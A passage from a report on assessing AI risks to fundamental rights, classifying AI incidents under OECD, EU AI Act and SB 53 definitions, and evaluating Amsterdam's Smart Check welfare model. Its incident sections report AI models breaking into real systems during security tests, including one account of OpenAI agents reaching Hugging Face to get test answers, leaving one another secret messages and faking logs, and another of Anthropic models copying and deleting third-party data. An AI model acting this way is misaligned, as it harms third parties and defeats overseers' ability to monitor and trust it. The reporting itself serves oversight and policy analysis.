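| 2 | 9 ("almost certain") | 47.1 | Pass |
| 10 | 9 | 72.3 | Reduce the risk |
| 10 | 10 | 79.3 | Rethink the system |

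The bank could therefore consider a severe violation of dignity almost certain and still pass, because ease of reversal nearly halves the severity. But the effort grade reflects how easily an employee can override a decision, which differs from irremediability in the Guiding Principles. An employee can correct a refusal in two minutes, but the applicant may have lost the house a month earlier.

Human oversight also lowers the score three times, through the 1.0 in the questionnaire, the 2 for effort and the 1 for likelihood. If the employees in fact approve whatever the chatbot suggests, all three grades are wrong.

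A bigger problem is that likelihood covers only errors. The Austrian postal company interfered with people's rights when it inferred their politics, whether or not the inference was correct. An assessor who read FRIAct's definition literally would give a very accurate version of that algorithm a likelihood of 1. Even if it received the maximum grades for intensity and effort, and the same questionnaire result as LoanLens, the algorithm would score 16.3 and pass comfortably despite being unlawful.

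After launch, the assessor averages the likelihood with a grade for the system's error rate. LoanLens has to be 80% accurate, which gives a grade of 2, and its score for dignity rises to 18.6. At 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, the score would be 24.9 if nothing else changed. The system would still meet FRIAct's pass mark, although it would fail the bank's separate accuracy rule.

The choice of rights also limits the result. The nine in the matrix include the right to marry and the freedom to conduct a business, but not privacy, data protection, non-discrimination or the right to an effective remedy, which FRA says an assessor should always consider. The questionnaire does cover data and fairness, but none of these four rights has its own score, so LoanLens could not fail on any of them.

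A result of 13.5 combines one team's grades for one right with weights that Cosentini and colleagues call arbitrary and offer as a starting point. It doesn't mean that 13.5% of applicants suffer an interference, or that a court would probably side with the bank. The result can still be useful within a project. If the same team rescored LoanLens after a change and dignity rose from 13.5 to 40, somebody should find out why. The separate grades are more informative than the total because a reader who sees "intensity 10, likelihood 1" knows which figure to question.

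FRIAct also has a few "blocking" answers that stop the assessment, however good the average of the other answers is. The assessment stops if nobody can overrule the system's decisions, or if the bank would be unable to correct unfair behaviour. Much of the argument about scoring rights is about whether the rest of the assessment should also use strict limits instead of averages.

### Boundaries, grades and rankings

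Gasiola and colleagues report that the legal scholars Yeung and Bygrave understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how much of a right an organisation can use up. Other critics doubt that anyone can measure the value of a right without contradiction.

Dignity is a good example of the objection, because Cosentini and colleagues say that lawyers should treat it as an absolute right, like freedom from torture. No benefit can justify violating an absolute right, so a pass mark of 50 out of 100 has no legal meaning. The objection also applies to trade-offs between people. When the supermarket's hiring tool spares younger applicants at the expense of older ones, the younger applicants' gain does not compensate any of the older ones.

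Most rights aren't absolute, and whether an interference violates them depends on how serious it is. A bank that reads three months of an applicant's transactions interferes less than one that reads ten years of them. The EU's highest court considers how serious an interference is when it decides whether a limit on a right is proportionate, so judges already grade interferences by seriousness. An assessor who refused to do so could not apply the legal test, or tell a bank with 40 possible interferences and two lawyers which to examine first.

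Malgieri and Santos (2025) propose grading severity openly. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the grade would take into account objective facts, the real consequences for people's lives, and how those people perceive the interference. Perception is reasonable to include, because a camera in a care home may reassure one resident and humiliate another. But it would be safer to let perception raise a grade and never lower it, because people who don't know about an interference can't object to it, and people who have lived with surveillance for years may have stopped noticing it.

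Gasiola and colleagues defend a more limited kind of measurement, an ordinal scale with ranked grades like those assessors already use for harms. Courts supply some of the ranking when they decide that one right outweighs another. Gasiola and colleagues accept that money is a poor unit for many rights, although courts award sums for some violations. For example, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. That sum compensates for a breach, and the Commission could not have paid it in advance for permission to transfer the data.

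Multiplying grades that only rank severity and likelihood can make the order of the results arbitrary. If an assessor grades both from 1 to 4, an interference with severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6, and ranks above one with severity 4 and likelihood 1, which scores 4. If the assessor relabels the four grades of severity as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the scores become 6 and 8, and the order reverses even though the interferences are the same. FRIAct averages and multiplies its grades, so they need to contain more information than a ranking.

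Courts also weigh rights case by case more than they rank them in general. Data protection may outweigh a company's freedom to do business in one case but not in another, because the facts differ. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* therefore suggests reasoning in words. The assessor works through what-if scenarios, from general to specific, and reaches conclusions that hold until a new fact defeats them. For the loan tool, one conclusion might be that the bank may read transactions to check what an applicant can afford, unless they reveal the person's religion or health. This is more informative to the bank's programmers than a score of 6, but less useful for deciding which of 40 problems to fix this month.

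Putting severity first answers part of Yeung and Bygrave's objection. Gasiola and colleagues agree that when a system affects the core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. They then allow such a system to move from the banned class to the high-risk class if the probability is very low. Whether that is acceptable depends on which event has the low probability. If police cameras scan every face in a station, the interference with privacy is certain. Wrongful arrest is a separate event, so a low rate of it does not make the interference any less likely.

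The positions are compatible if assessors use grades only to choose what to investigate and to compare safeguards. Assessors should not use grades to decide whether an interference with a right is justified, because a low grade cannot replace the legal test.

### Risk hacking

A sensible method can still produce a bad result when the people who apply it benefit from a low score, a problem Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". Providers and deployers assess their own systems, and the Act leaves probability and severity open to several interpretations, so a company can choose whichever gives the lowest risk. For example, a company that estimates probability only from the harms it has recorded has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

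The bank could do this without writing anything false, by reviewing 50 of its 3,000 refusals, finding no mistakes and entering a likelihood of zero. But at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 50 is compatible with error rates of up to nearly 6%, or about 175 wrongful refusals a year. If the assessor entered that upper limit instead, the bank would have a reason to review more cases, since a larger clean sample would lower the figure.

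The stakes are highest when a provider decides whether the high-risk rules apply to its system at all. Article 6(3) exempts systems that, for instance, only prepare a decision, and the provider itself judges whether its system qualifies. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call this preparatory, but if the software is wrong and no official notices, the person could lose their right to asylum. FRA also found that interviewees discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

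Gasiola and colleagues describe an incentive but do not document a company that acted on it. FRA's interviews suggest that ignorance may be at least as common as deliberate omission. A deployer that has never thought about the presumption of innocence will leave it out of the assessment in good faith, and its file will look much like that of a company that left it out on purpose. The choice of measures can also shape an honest assessment. One deployer in recruitment told FRA that, when measuring bias, "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

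A company can choose a convenient reading of "necessary" as easily as a convenient probability, so replacing numbers with words would not solve the problem. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. The bank would then have to report both the chance of a wrongful refusal per application and the expected number per year. Outside checks matter more, because the Act lets most providers of the listed high-risk systems verify their own compliance without publishing the full results. FRA concludes that such self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise to examine it.

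### An acceptable risk to a right

The draft standard prEN 18228 makes the dispute a practical matter for engineers. It counts interference with a right as harm, so a provider's criteria for acceptable risk have to cover rights too. According to CEN-CENELEC's published contents list, the provider needs criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk.

The draft's Annex C covers fundamental rights, including how their legal protection varies and how to set criteria for accepting interferences with them. Annex D covers the objective evidence behind such criteria. CEN-CENELEC labels both annexes "informative", which means they offer guidance and impose no requirements. A provider could therefore claim to follow the standard while using a criterion that Annex C doesn't suggest.

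Setting a maximum score, as in a safety assessment, works badly for rights. The next table applies the supermarket's method, with grades from 1 to 5, to two interferences at the bank.

| | The tool reads an applicant's account records | An employee uses the tool to look up a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5, because it happens with every application | 1 |
| Severity | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 10 | 4 |
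| Can the bank justify it? | Yes, if the tool reads only what the decision requires | No |

With a limit of 6, the bank would have to stop reading records it needs but could accept the snooping. The scores rank the necessary reading as worse than the snooping because they don't account for whether either is justified.

FRA defines "acceptable" differently, to mean that an organisation has either avoided interfering with the right or reduced the interference until it is justified. If a company needs to call somebody back, for instance, it may collect the person's phone number, but it should collect nothing else and delete the number afterwards. This definition suits interferences that the provider intends. Although they are certain to happen, they can be acceptable if they are necessary and proportionate.

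An intended interference can never be acceptable under this definition if it violates an absolute right. Nobody intends the employee's snooping and nothing could justify it, but no bank can reduce its probability to zero, so an estimate of likelihood is useful. The bank can restrict access to open applications, log every search and check the logs, then estimate how often snooping would still occur. If the bank calls the remaining risk acceptable, it means only that the system may run despite that risk. The neighbour keeps every legal claim if snooping occurs.

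A provider should ask separately whether each intended interference with a right is justified, and how likely an unjustified interference still is after all reasonable safeguards. The answers can't offset each other when the provider judges the overall residual risk. For example, if a loan tool discriminates against women, excellent data protection does not make the system acceptable.

The provider's answer is also provisional because, as FRA notes, providers and deployers can assess risks to rights, but only courts decide whether somebody has violated one. The provider may also know little about how a customer will use the system. A tool that is acceptable in a bank where trained staff examine every refusal may be unacceptable in a branch where one employee approves 200 decisions an hour.

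Public deployers can go further than the provider did. Gill-Pedro argues that the Act fixes the provider's duties almost completely, so that the same product can circulate throughout the EU, but sets only a minimum for assessments under Article 27. A public job centre could examine more rights than Article 27 requires, consult the jobseekers a tool would score, and then decide not to use the tool. In Gill-Pedro's view, the provider could not challenge that decision as a barrier to trade. The argument depends on an analogy with court rulings about how shops may sell goods, so a judge might disagree. But it would be odd if a public authority had to take a risk to rights because the provider had judged it acceptable.

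## Classifying what has happened: malfunction, near miss, incident or breach

Some residual risk remains after every assessment, so something eventually goes wrong with a system in use. The provider then has to classify the event, because the classification determines whether the law requires a report, who receives it and how soon. The OECD, the EU and California each use their own categories, and an event covered by one set may not be covered by another.

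### The OECD's incidents and hazards

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definitions, written after a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It can also be a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights.

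The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of the same harms. In engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, but the OECD uses the term for an event or circumstance. Its explanatory notes broaden it further to include near misses and even "AI-related risks" if these could lead to an incident.

| In the hospital | Engineer's term | OECD's term |
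|---|---|---|
| The tool can recommend 800 milligrams for a child who needs 80 | Hazard | AI hazard |
| The tool recommends 800 milligrams and a pharmacist catches it | Near miss | AI hazard |
| An assessor puts the chance of kidney damage at one in 8,000 | Part of a risk estimate | AI hazard |
| A child suffers kidney damage | Harm | AI incident |

Two labels are too few for a risk file. An assessor who reads that a product had "12 AI hazards" last year can't tell whether it had 12 faults, 12 near misses or 12 predictions of harm. Two may be enough for the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which needs to separate events that caused harm from those that didn't.

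The OECD's other terms overlap too. An annex to the 2024 paper uses "harm" for both potential and actual harm, although the paper's main distinction is between the two. The 2024 notes place risks under hazards, while the OECD's 2026 guidance on due diligence includes incidents and hazards in its definition of risk. Anyone who combines figures from the two documents should check which term includes the other in each.

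Since violations of rights count as harm, an AI incident can occur without an injury or a malfunction. The Welsh police's scan of Edward Bridges outside the defence exhibition would qualify because a court found a breach, even though the software's only match that day was correct. The London police's stop of Shaun Thompson would also qualify, although the court found no breach, because the OECD's notes treat psychological harm as harm to health. An incident can also occur before anyone uses a system, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information.

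The 2026 guidance repeats both definitions, except that "violations" of human rights have become a "failure to respect" them, and the word "fundamental" has gone from the list of rights that other laws protect. "Failure to respect" probably fits companies better. Human rights treaties bind states, so a company might argue that it can't violate one, but businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles. In most cases, both wordings should lead to the same result.

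### "Serious incident" in the AI Act

The AI Act has a narrower term, "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it results in one of four outcomes, whether directly or indirectly.

| Point | Outcome | Does it require harm or disruption? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health | Yes |
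| (b) | Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption | Yes |
| (c) | Someone infringes obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights | No |
| (d) | Property or the environment suffers serious harm | Yes |

Point (a) covers the child's kidney damage. The nurse gave the drug, but the tool indirectly led to the injury, which is enough. If the pharmacist catches the 800-milligram dose, there is no serious incident, because none of the four points covers a near miss.

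Point (b) is hard to apply because almost every disruption of infrastructure is eventually reversed. Suppose an AI system that balances a power grid blacks out a city for six hours. The disruption is serious but not irreversible, so on a literal reading it doesn't count. If a hospital patient dies because of the blackout, point (a) applies instead. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined and that companies have widely criticised them.

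Point (d) depends on the word "serious" as well. A delivery robot that scratches a car has harmed property, but hardly seriously.

Under point (c), by contrast, an infringement is sufficient. When the supermarket's hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, an authority doesn't have to find anyone who lost a job or felt distressed. The point also lacks the word "serious", so a single applicant would be enough if a court read it literally. Perset and Aranda describe their definition of a serious AI incident as aligned with the Act's, but theirs requires a *serious* violation or breach.

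Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act refers to an "incident *or* malfunctioning", and the first word would be redundant if it covered only malfunctions. This wording matters for the same hiring tool. Law firm Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists the Commission's examples of an incident or malfunction: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These all sound like failures, so a provider that used the list as a filter would overlook a tool that accurately reproduces an employer's old prejudices.

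### Draft guidance and delayed duties

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the national market surveillance authority about any serious incident. The European Commission invited comments on its draft guidance until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the draft is only an indication of the Commission's thinking.

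The draft guidance would make point (c) much narrower. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), an infringement would be reportable only if it interfered with rights significantly and on a large scale. Without these conditions, authorities could receive a report about every mishandled file. But neither condition is in the Act, and guidance can't amend a law. It's unclear whether the supermarket's 150 discriminatory rejections a year would be "large scale". If the chain decided they weren't and didn't report them, a court could disagree.

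The delay to the high-risk rules gives the Commission some time. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those rules start in December 2027.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains. The Office has been able to enforce this duty since August. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists.

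| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row has no counterpart in Article 3(49). A company whose model is stolen has five days to report the theft, even if nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone. That is half the time allowed after a death, which makes sense if quick reports are meant to prevent harm.

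OpenAI's reporting in 2026 shows how unsettled the boundary of a reportable incident is. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a report about AI agents that took over a website, although they stole nothing and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

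### California's critical safety incidents

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Kind of event | What makes it reportable | Harm or sign of risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | Harm |
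| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results; the law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Harm |
| The developer or user loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Harm |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Sign of risk |

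Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so whoever copies them has a copy of the model. In California, a theft of weights that injures nobody isn't reportable under the first category. The list also leaves out violations of rights, so a model that discriminated against a million job applicants would not cause a critical safety incident, although it could cause a serious incident in the EU.

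Only the fourth category lets the state learn about a danger before anyone is hurt. Deception is worth reporting because a model that misleads its developer could also hide other faults. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that the category has too many conditions. A developer must establish that the model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen before it has to report, even though the purpose of reporting is to find such things out. New York and Illinois define this category the same way.

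The reporting duty is light. A developer has 15 days to send a short description of the event, including its date, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law's first prominent test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to get the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold".

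A spokesperson for the Office said that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is fair, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. But the break-in wasn't trivial, and a report this short takes a developer very little effort. Arnold and Llerena would require basic reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

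### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which a model had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's longer analysis, published in September, added a fourth.

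| Case | What the model did wrong | Known effects on others | What was merely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, despite strong signs that the internet was real | 15 outside systems ran the software, and the model entered a security company's database | More people could have installed the software during the hour it was available |
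| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, having recognised that it was real | The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Someone could have misused the copied data |
| An internal research model | Misread evidence that its surroundings were real until late in the run | The model broke into a company's system | The attack could have continued |
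| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access to third parties' systems | In September, Anthropic had not yet examined this case as closely |

The open connection was a failure in every case. As with the dosing tool, whether the models also failed depends on what was required of them. They were told to find the text but not which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated.

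By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation of the cause. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and had been reckless. METR, the evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate independently. The companies had suffered the same intrusions under either explanation, so a record with separate fields for cause and harm would have needed a correction only in the cause field.

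The hazard in the third case was greater than the outcome suggests. The case looks the mildest because the model stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on, so the stop was partly luck.

The three sets of definitions give different results for these cases.

| Case | OECD | AI Act, Article 3(49) | SB 53 |
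|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Incident, if the intrusion cost the security company money or reputation | Only if the harm to property was serious, or someone infringed a law protecting rights | Apparently not |
| Opus 4.7 | Incident, because the company lost records | Possibly, because of the deleted records or the copied user data | Apparently not |
| Research model | Incident if the break-in caused a loss, otherwise a hazard | Probably not, unless someone infringed a law protecting rights | Apparently not |
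| Early Opus 4.6 | Incident or hazard, depending on the loss | Unclear | Apparently not |
| A misconfigured test in which the model never reaches anyone | Hazard | No | No |

The answers in the OECD column depend on a note under which financial and reputational damage to organisations counts as harm to property. A company that lost no data may still have been harmed in this sense if it had to pay someone to clean up.

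The SB 53 column is the simplest. There were no known deaths or injuries, and the deception category is hard to satisfy because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. Mission Local states that the law did not cover Anthropic's incidents.

It is disputed whether the EU AI Act applied at all. Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's case probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI's case was reportable but that future cases may not be. The exemption is much harder to defend for a test that deletes a third party's records than for one that stays inside a laboratory.

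The Commission has acted before lawyers have agreed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Commission's questions, which include how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

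### How many incidents there were

"How many" has several correct answers, even for Anthropic's cases alone.

| What counts as one entry | Number |
|---|---|
| A test partner whose misconfigured tests led to break-ins | 1 |
| An incident, as Anthropic counted in July | 3 |
| An incident, as Anthropic counted in September | 4 |
| A run in which a model attacked a real system | 7 |
| An outside system that ran the malicious software | 15 |
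| A run in the first review in which a model could have obtained internet access | 141,006 |

Under the OECD's definitions, each run counted in the last row was arguably an AI hazard if an open connection could plausibly lead to a break-in. The table leaves out a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Including this case would raise the September count from four to five.

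Rates vary even more than counts. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review involved an attack on a real system, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found seven such runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, but not because the models had become safer. Most of the extra records showed no sign of internet access, which a model would need to reach an outside system.

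Public databases are also limited to what somebody has disclosed or noticed. The AI Incident Database, which Rao and colleagues compared with developers' model cards, draws mostly on news reports. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet, a database of news reports would probably have recorded none of these cases.

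### Counting malfunctions as harms

The regional health service's chatbot sometimes gives parents of feverish babies advice meant for adults. The earlier estimate of that risk yields four different counts, which a database can confuse if it mixes malfunctions with harms.

| Rule for making an entry | Entries a year |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gave unsafe advice | 200 |
| A parent followed it | 100 |
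| A baby with a serious infection stayed at home | 10 |
| A baby died or suffered brain damage | 1 |

The number of near misses is uncertain too, because it depends on whether the compiler judges with hindsight. Nine babies had an infection and escaped lasting damage, so with hindsight there were nine near misses. But when the chatbot gave its advice, nobody knew which babies were infected. Any of the 199 cases without lasting damage could plausibly have ended badly, so a compiler who judges by what people knew at the time would enter 199.

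A newspaper that read the first row as a count of injured babies would overstate the injuries by a factor of 200. Counting each entry as a harm can also make the service look worse when its checks improve. Suppose that in the first year it learns of only 20 unsafe answers, from complaints. In the second year, nurses read every conversation about a baby within the hour, find all 200 unsafe answers and phone the parents in time to prevent any injury. The number of entries rises tenfold, from 20 to 200, even though injuries fall from one to none.

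Counting model failures as harms would also punish developers for testing. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulation of a misconfigured test to see how often its models would misbehave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These are model failures and good evidence of a hazard, but they injured nobody and damaged no real system. If a database listed them as harms, the company that tested most thoroughly would have the worst record, and its competitors would have a reason to test less.

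It is also a mistake to record harm only when something has malfunctioned. Such a record would omit the sexualised images of real women that Grok produced in the weeks when the feature did what its users asked. It would also omit the hiring tool's discrimination if the tool had accurately learned the chain's past decisions.

Separate fields prevent most of these mistakes. The health service could make one entry for the chatbot's failure to ask for a patient's age, and record under it 200 unsafe answers, ten babies in a hazardous situation and one baby with brain damage. Another field could show whether anyone had infringed a right. A regulator that needs only serious incidents could then extract the one injury, and an engineer could use the other 199 cases to find which questions the chatbot misunderstands.

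## One system assessed from start to finish: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tried it on real applicants for a few months and then abandoned it. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project together and published their findings in 2025. The city gave them code, documents and several versions of the model. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, explains that data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

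### How the city built and tested the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, be right more often and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to one internal projection, the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

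Smart Check gave each application a score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. The label "investigation-worthy" recorded an official's judgement, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

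In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

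### The live pilot and its end

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The legal scholar Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, takes the main figures from the city's final evaluation. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. For each flagged application, an employee went through a six-question checklist and decided whether an enforcement specialist should investigate. The specialist then gave advice, and another employee decided on the benefit.

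Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model had led to more investigations, and that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. However, according to a summary of the final evaluation by the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

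In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. By the city's rough estimate, Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves.

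### Failures

The city required Smart Check to choose applications better than caseworkers did and to spread wrongful flags evenly between groups. The next table converts Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the first version into numbers of people.

| First version, per 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |
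| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

In three of the rows, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. The first version failed on that measure by about 30%.

Equalising one row can widen the gap in another when the share of people who need investigating differs between groups. In these data, investigators judged that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating. Suppose the city had cut the wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 and kept their 354 correct ones. Both groups would then carry the same burden, but only 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, against 40% for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse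 Reports found that the city's actual correction had this side effect.

The first version was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction also widened this gap. A city spokesperson confirmed that the analysis of bias had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem, arguing that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women.

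The pilot's threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of needing investigation in the training data, where about half the cases needed it. If only 7% of real applicants need investigating, the same score means a chance of about 9%, and the threshold would have to be about 0.94 to mean a 56% chance. The calculation is rough because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but it shows how a model can perform well on its training data and flag far too many people afterwards. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix.

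The bias against women is harder to judge because the pilot was small. If half of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 13% of the time. On those assumptions, the city was right to call the result inconclusive, but it also had no good evidence that the model was fair. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much bias is acceptable.

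The disagreement about accuracy may come from the comparison with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. But according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any judgment about which was better relies on older data about caseworkers.

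Those older data show that the caseworkers were biased too, and were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. The city had tested its staff for this, which few organisations do before they adopt a model. When it ended the pilot, it went back to a process with known failures.

Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that officials had altered the results they returned. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

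### Hazards

A wrong flag is the most obvious hazard. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. The city may also delay payments until the investigation ends. Someone without savings could then miss a rent payment, even if the city eventually approves the full benefit.

A correct flag can cause harm too. The label covers paperwork errors as well as fraud, so the model could correctly flag a person who is entitled to the full benefit but has left out a document. That person faces the same questions and delay. A correct flag can also lead to a lower benefit or a rejection. The city may be entitled to refuse, but the applicant still needs money to live on. The flag may also save the same person from a debt.

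When the model misses an application that needs investigating, the hazard is overpayment. According to the figures for the first version, the model missed about 261 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, more than half of those who needed investigating. If caseworkers also missed them, some would have received too much money and had to repay it later. This was the harm the city most wanted to prevent, and a test that counts only wrongful flags would not reveal it.

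The staff who receive the score can increase or reduce the danger. The city trained them not to trust the model too much and gave them written instructions, according to its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*. But one question on their checklist asked whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. An employee who starts from the model's reasons may find it harder to notice that those reasons are irrelevant. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

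### Risk

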